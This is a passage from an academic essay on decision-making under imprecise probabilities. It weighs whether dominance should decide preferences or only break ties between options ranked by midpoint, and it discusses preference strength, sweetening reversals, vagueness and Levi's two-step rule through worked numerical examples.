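If B's middle value rises from 50 to 51.01 and nothing else changes, B is better than A by 0.01 on the middle function, so A no longer dominates. The middle values are not at the ends of the ranges, so neither range changes, and CD is still 0.01. Under the decisive rule, the strength of the preference for A falls from 1 to 0.01.

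The table compares the four roles on both versions of this pair and on Bradley's two coin bets, one on heads on the next toss and one on ten heads in a row. The coin bets have the same range, and the single-toss bet weakly dominates the other. Strengths are in brackets.

| Role of dominance | B's middle value is 50 | B's middle value is 51.01 | One head or ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ground | A | unranked | one head |
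| Decisive | A (1) | A (0.01) | one head (1) |
| Tie-breaker | A (0.01) | A (0.01) | one head (0) |
| No role | A (0.01) | A (0.01) | tied (0) |

Under the decisive rule, most of the drop in preference strength happens at a single point. The preference for A is full when B's middle value is 50.99 and almost zero when it is 51.01. Vinding criticises a similar jump in maximality, where a tiny change in one expected value can create or destroy a full preference. The decisive rule avoids the jump when one option is constant, because CD is already close to 1 when dominance fails. If the ranges overlap heavily, CD is far below 1 at that point, and most of the jump remains.

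### A small sweetening that reverses the order

Combining the two rules can also produce a reversal that neither produces alone. Suppose there are three states and P contains every probability function that gives each of them a probability above 0. A person might have this set if they know nothing about the states except that all are possible. B pays 1 in the third state and nothing otherwise. A pays the same as B, plus 0.5 in the second state. If p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the second and third states, then

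E_p(A) = 0.5p₂ + p₃ and E_p(B) = p₃.

A's expected value exceeds B's by 0.5p₂, which is always positive, so A strictly dominates B. But both options' expected values get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 without reaching either, so both ranges run from 0 to 1 and both midpoints are 0.5. The decisive rule and the tie-breaking rule both rank A above B.

Option B⁺ pays 0.01 more than B in every state, so its range is 0.01 to 1.01 and its midpoint is 0.51. A does not dominate B⁺, because B⁺ is better when p₂ is below 0.02, and B⁺ does not dominate A either. Both rules therefore rank the two options by midpoint, which puts B⁺ above A.

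| Probabilities of the three states | A | B | B⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

A sweetening of a millionth would have the same effect. B⁺ is never ahead of A by as much as the sweetening, while A is ahead by nearly 0.5 on some functions. It is hard to see why such a small improvement should be enough to rank B⁺ first.

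Under maximality alone, A ranks above B, and A and B⁺ are unranked. Under midpoints alone, A and B tie, and B⁺ ranks above A. Neither rule alone reverses a strict preference for A when B⁺ replaces B. The reversal happens only when the rules are combined so that dominance ranks A above B despite their tied midpoints, and midpoints then rank B⁺ above A.

Clifton had described a case of this kind in 2025, with options *a*, *b* and *b*⁺, as an objection to using midpoints whenever neither option dominates the other. An arbitrarily small sweetening of *b* turns a strict preference for *a* over *b* into a strict preference for *b*⁺ over *a*. Vinding replies that the reversal is less stark when preferences come in degrees, because the preference for *b*⁺ is very slight. In our example, CD(B⁺, A) is 0.01/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.01.

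Vinding also shows that such cases are rare. An arbitrarily small sweetening can put B above A only if B's midpoint is already at least as high as A's. If A also dominates B, their midpoints must be equal, and so must their ranges.

The reversal is milder if dominance only breaks ties. Under the decisive rule, the preference goes from a strength of 1 for A to 0.01 for B⁺. Under the tie-breaking rule, it goes from 0 to 0.01 for B⁺. The order reverses either way, but under the tie-breaking rule, a person who lets strength guide their actions would barely change what they do.

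### The case for breaking ties

The strongest consideration in favour of the tie-breaking rule is that it makes the ranking no worse. The equivalence proof shows that every option that dominates another still ranks above it, so putting midpoints first cannot lead a person to choose an option that is worse on every function in P. A person who always takes the higher-ranked option will act exactly as they would under the decisive rule.

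The tie-breaking rule also makes the strength of preference change gradually. When the ranges have some width, small changes in their endpoints produce small changes in CD, and changes between the endpoints produce none. Under the decisive rule, a single function in P can determine whether the strength is 1 or 0.01. If it is unclear whether that function belongs in P, it is equally unclear whether the person has a full preference or almost none.

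Vinding accepts some discontinuity in the decisive rule because the options themselves change when dominance fails, with one going from better everywhere to better only somewhere. Vinding defends the discontinuity this way for pairs with identical ranges, where the order can reverse. But the drop from 1 to 0.01 occurs in a much larger class of pairs, including any in which one option dominates the other by a small margin and both have wide ranges. If a change from "everywhere" to "almost everywhere" justifies that drop, it seems also to justify much of what Vinding objects to in maximality.

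### The case for letting dominance decide

But a strength of 0.01 is an odd description of the earlier choice between two job offers from the same start-up, one with a larger signing bonus. The offers' ranges overlap almost completely, yet the person has no reason to hesitate, because the offer with the larger bonus is slightly better on every probability function.

The problem has practical consequences if people use strength to guide action in the ways Vinding suggests. Suppose a person divides their money between A and B and gives A a share of (1 + strength)/2, so that a strength of 0 means an even split and a strength of 1 means everything goes to A. (The formula is ours, but any split that rises gradually with strength would have the same problem.) If A is worth 1, 51 and 101 under the three probability functions and B is worth 0, 50 and 100, a strength of 0.01 puts 50.5% into A and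 49.5% into B. If returns are proportional to the money, this split is worth 0.505, 50.505 and 100.505, which is 0.495 less than giving everything to A under every function. So a person who starts from a rule that respects dominance ends up choosing a dominated split.

The same strength is a poor guide to gathering information, because a weak preference seems to call for more research before choosing even when that research is worthless. If A is better on all three functions, finding out which of them is right would not change the choice, however wide the ranges are.

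CD also shrinks when we add a large shared background. If A is a sure 1 and B is a sure 0, adding the previous section's prospect with a range of −5 to 5 to both options lowers CD from 1 to 1/10. If the prospect ranges from −500 to 500, CD is 1/1,000. A person who counted enough of the world's uncertain consequences in both totals would have almost no preference about anything. The decisive rule prevents this when A dominates, because A still leads by 1 on every function and the strength stays at 1.

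Some dominance rankings do not depend on the boundaries of P. If A pays 1 more than B in every state, A is better by 1 under every probability function, inside P or outside it. But CD for the same pair falls as P gets larger and the ranges get wider. The tie-breaking rule therefore makes a clear preference depend on boundaries that are often vague. The decisive rule has the same problem when A's lead over B varies across probability functions and comes close to 0.

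### What the degree is a degree of

These arguments seem to conflict because a degree can measure either how large A's advantage is or how confident a person should be that A has the advantage at all. For the one-point pair, a strength of 0.01 sounds right as a measure of size, because the advantage is small compared with what is at stake overall. A strength of 1 sounds right as a measure of confidence, because a person can be fully confident that A has the advantage. Much of the dispute between the two rules disappears once we measure size and confidence separately.

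In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Mogensen, a judge of the competition, observes that maximality is meant to determine whether a person should prefer one option to another, which looks like a yes-or-no question. There would be answers in between only if some claims were neither simply true nor simply false. Even then, the claim that A is better should be completely true if it is true on every function in P, so the degree for the one-point pair would again be 1.

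CD measures how far apart the two ranges are, relative to their widths. It doesn't measure the absolute size of the advantage, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand raises A's lead from 1 to 1,000 but leaves CD at 0.01. It also doesn't measure confidence in the direction of the advantage, because it ignores which values of A and B belong to the same function. It would measure confidence if A's value could come from one function while B's came from another, but only one function can be right.

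A better measure of confidence uses A's lead over B, A − B, under each probability function. We can apply D to the range of these leads, dividing the range's midpoint by its half-width. If the lead is the same positive amount under every function, the half-width is 0 and we set the degree to 1.

| A | B | A − B | CD(A, B) | Decisive rule | D(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 51, 101 | 0, 50, 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
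| 1, 51, 101 | 0, 51.01, 100 | 1, −0.01, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.50 |

D(A − B) handles the top two rows better than either rule. It gives 1 when A dominates and falls only to 0.98 when B gets slightly ahead on one function. The small fall makes sense because someone who chooses A in the middle row can lose at most 0.01, and finding out which function is right could save them no more than that. Shared background cancels in the subtraction, so it doesn't affect this degree. The sweetening doesn't reverse it either. In the three-state example, A − B⁺ ranges from −0.01 to 0.49, which gives 0.96 in favour of A.

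Clifton suggests this direction in the judges' comments because CD violates independence. The drawback is that the preferences can form a cycle. In the previous section's example, A beats B and B beats C, each to degree 0.2, and C beats A to degree 0.6. Clifton is not sure that graded preferences have to avoid cycles. They may not have to if the degrees only describe how strongly the reasons favor one option over the other in each comparison, but a person who has to choose among A, B and C still needs some way to pick one.

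Choosing with midpoints and measuring confidence with D(A − B) doesn't work in general, because the two can favour different options. In the bottom row of the table, A's midpoint is 2 and B's is 1.5, so the person would choose A, but D(A − B) favours B to degree 0.5. They can conflict only when neither option dominates the other. When A dominates B, we can therefore coherently say that midpoints rank A first and that confidence in A is complete, which is close to what the decisive rule does. For the remaining pairs, a person who wants a measure of confidence has to decide whether it should depend on the ranges or on the leads.

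### Leaving dominance out

Vinding also considers dropping the dominance clause and relying on CD alone, capped at 1 and −1. The strength then reaches 1 only when A's range lies entirely above B's or touches it from above. Vinding thinks this may be more plausible for someone who holds that only the range of each option's expected values matters, not how the options compare under each probability function.

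Such a person has no reason to treat the one-point pair as a special case. They also have no reason to break ties by dominance, since dominance depends on how values pair up. If they take the view seriously, they must be indifferent between a bet on one head and a bet on ten heads in a row. Few people would accept this when they can calculate both bets' values for each possible bias of the coin.

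A technical argument against using dominance to break ties is that ties stop being transitive. Midpoints alone rank every pair, counting ties, and if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Now suppose dominance breaks ties, and A is worth 0, 1 and 2 on three functions, B is worth 2, 1 and 0, and C is worth 0, 0.5 and 2. All three midpoints are 1. A ranks above C because it weakly dominates C, but B is still level with both. Level pairs therefore can't be treated as equally good, and are better described as unranked. The combined ranking is also discontinuous, since an arbitrarily small improvement to one option can reverse it.

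These drawbacks seem acceptable. The gaps and reversals occur only among options with equal midpoints, where dropping the tie-breaker would mean ignoring that one option is never worse than another and sometimes better. Someone who has only the ranges cannot use the tie-breaker, and their information supports nothing beyond CD.

### Vagueness in the degrees

DiGiovanni's main worry about Vinding's proposal is that a person who adopts degrees to avoid sharp boundaries may find that the degrees are vague too. When DiGiovanni tries to weigh all the consequences of an action, including those nobody has thought of, the upper end of the range seems neither clearly further from 0 than the lower end nor clearly closer. If so, even the sign of the degree is unsettled. Clifton made a similar criticism as a judge, calling the boundaries of our representors "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice.

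The midpoint ranking is the same on all four of the earlier intervals for a pause in AI development, but the strength of the preference varies widely. D is 0.33 if the probability that a pause would help runs from 0.42 to 0.66, 0.5 if it runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and 1 if it runs from 0.50 to 0.70. If these intervals describe the same beliefs equally well, the strength of the preference could be anything from slight to complete.

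Vinding accepts that degrees can be vague but argues that they leave far fewer comparisons unsettled than maximality does. Suppose the lower end of A's range is somewhere between −12 and −8, the upper end is somewhere between 8 and 12, and the alternative is a sure 0. D is then between −0.2 and 0.2. Sweetening A by 1 raises D to between −0.1 and 0.3, though its sign is still unclear. A sweetening of more than 2 makes the midpoint positive wherever we draw the ends, but A dominates wherever we draw them only if the sweetening is more than 12.

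Midpoints have this advantage for all ranges like this one. If the lower end is between −L and −l and the upper end is between l and L, the midpoint is clearly positive after an improvement of more than (L − l)/2, while dominance requires more than L. Midpoints therefore never need more than half the improvement that dominance needs, but that can still be enormous. If l is 1 and L is a billion, even the sign of the midpoint is unclear until the improvement reaches nearly 500 million. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding of the long-term effects of most strategies is coarse enough to make this the usual situation.

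Vinding answers that we should compare strategies that differ as much as possible, such as the one that seems best and the one that seems worst. The expected difference between them should be larger, and the vagueness need not grow as fast. Vinding also believes that the arguments for some strategies, such as research to improve our estimates, are better than the arguments against them. DiGiovanni replies that any concrete strategy is likely to have large side effects that we can barely estimate, and that the burden of proof is on whoever claims an exception. This disagreement is about how vague the ends of the ranges are. The formula for CD can't settle it, because those ends are inputs to the formula.

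Vagueness about the ends of the ranges is a reason to keep dominance as a separate ground for a preference, even for someone who accepts that dominance never changes the midpoint order. If a preference for A over B rests on CD alone, uncertainty about the ends makes the strength of that preference uncertain. But a preference based on A yielding more than B in every state doesn't depend on the ends.

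### Levi's order

Levi's proposal also combines a rule that compares options under each probability function with one that uses a single summary value. Here, however, the order matters, and Levi applies E-admissibility before maximin.

If there are only two options, the set of probability functions is closed, and dominance is strict, then the order of the steps makes no difference here either. If A dominates B, then B is not E-admissible and has a lower worst-case value than A. If neither dominates, both are E-admissible and the choice depends on their worst-case values. With more than two options, the steps can conflict, because E-admissibility may remove the option with the best worst case.

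The order of the two rules changes the choice in Troffaes's six-option example. Options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, with lowest expected values of 1.12, 1.20 and 2.28, so Levi's rule selects option 3. Applying the worst-case rule first would select option 5, which has a certain value of 2.35, and leave no tie for E-admissibility to break. Option 3's expected value is at most 0.07 below option 5's and at most 0.35 above it, a trade most people would accept.

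Levi's order is harder to accept when the options that survive the first step are much riskier than those it removes. On the menu with three bets and a sure 0.5, E-admissibility removes the sure amount, and each remaining bet is worth −2 under one of the functions. A cautious person who follows Levi's rule then has to take one of these bets, unless they can commit to the equal mixture of them, even though caution was the reason for using the worst case in the second step. Applying maximality first avoids this conflict because it never removes all the options with the highest midpoint.

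Loui and colleagues, who cite Levi among the advocates of two-step methods, explain why such methods put expected value first. Rules such as maximin are weak because they ignore judgements about probability, so people should use them only when those judgements can settle nothing more. In their own discussion, the first step is interval dominance. The same reasoning gives some support to applying dominance before midpoints, because dominance uses the whole profile rather than only its ends.

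Loui and colleagues object that nobody has a good way to choose the second rule. Maximin is clearly unsuitable in some situations, and so is each of its rivals, but attempts to say which rule fits which situation have failed. Following the majority of the rules would be ad hoc, and acting only when all of them agree would be "cautious, but impotent". This objection also applies to the decisive rule, which needs an argument for using midpoints, and not some other Hurwicz rule, when dominance doesn't rank the options. Putting midpoints first gives the same ranking, so it faces the same objection, and it also makes the choice of α look more fundamental than it is. If A strictly dominates B and P is closed, A ranks above B for every α, so a person can be sure of that ranking without having decided how cautious to be.
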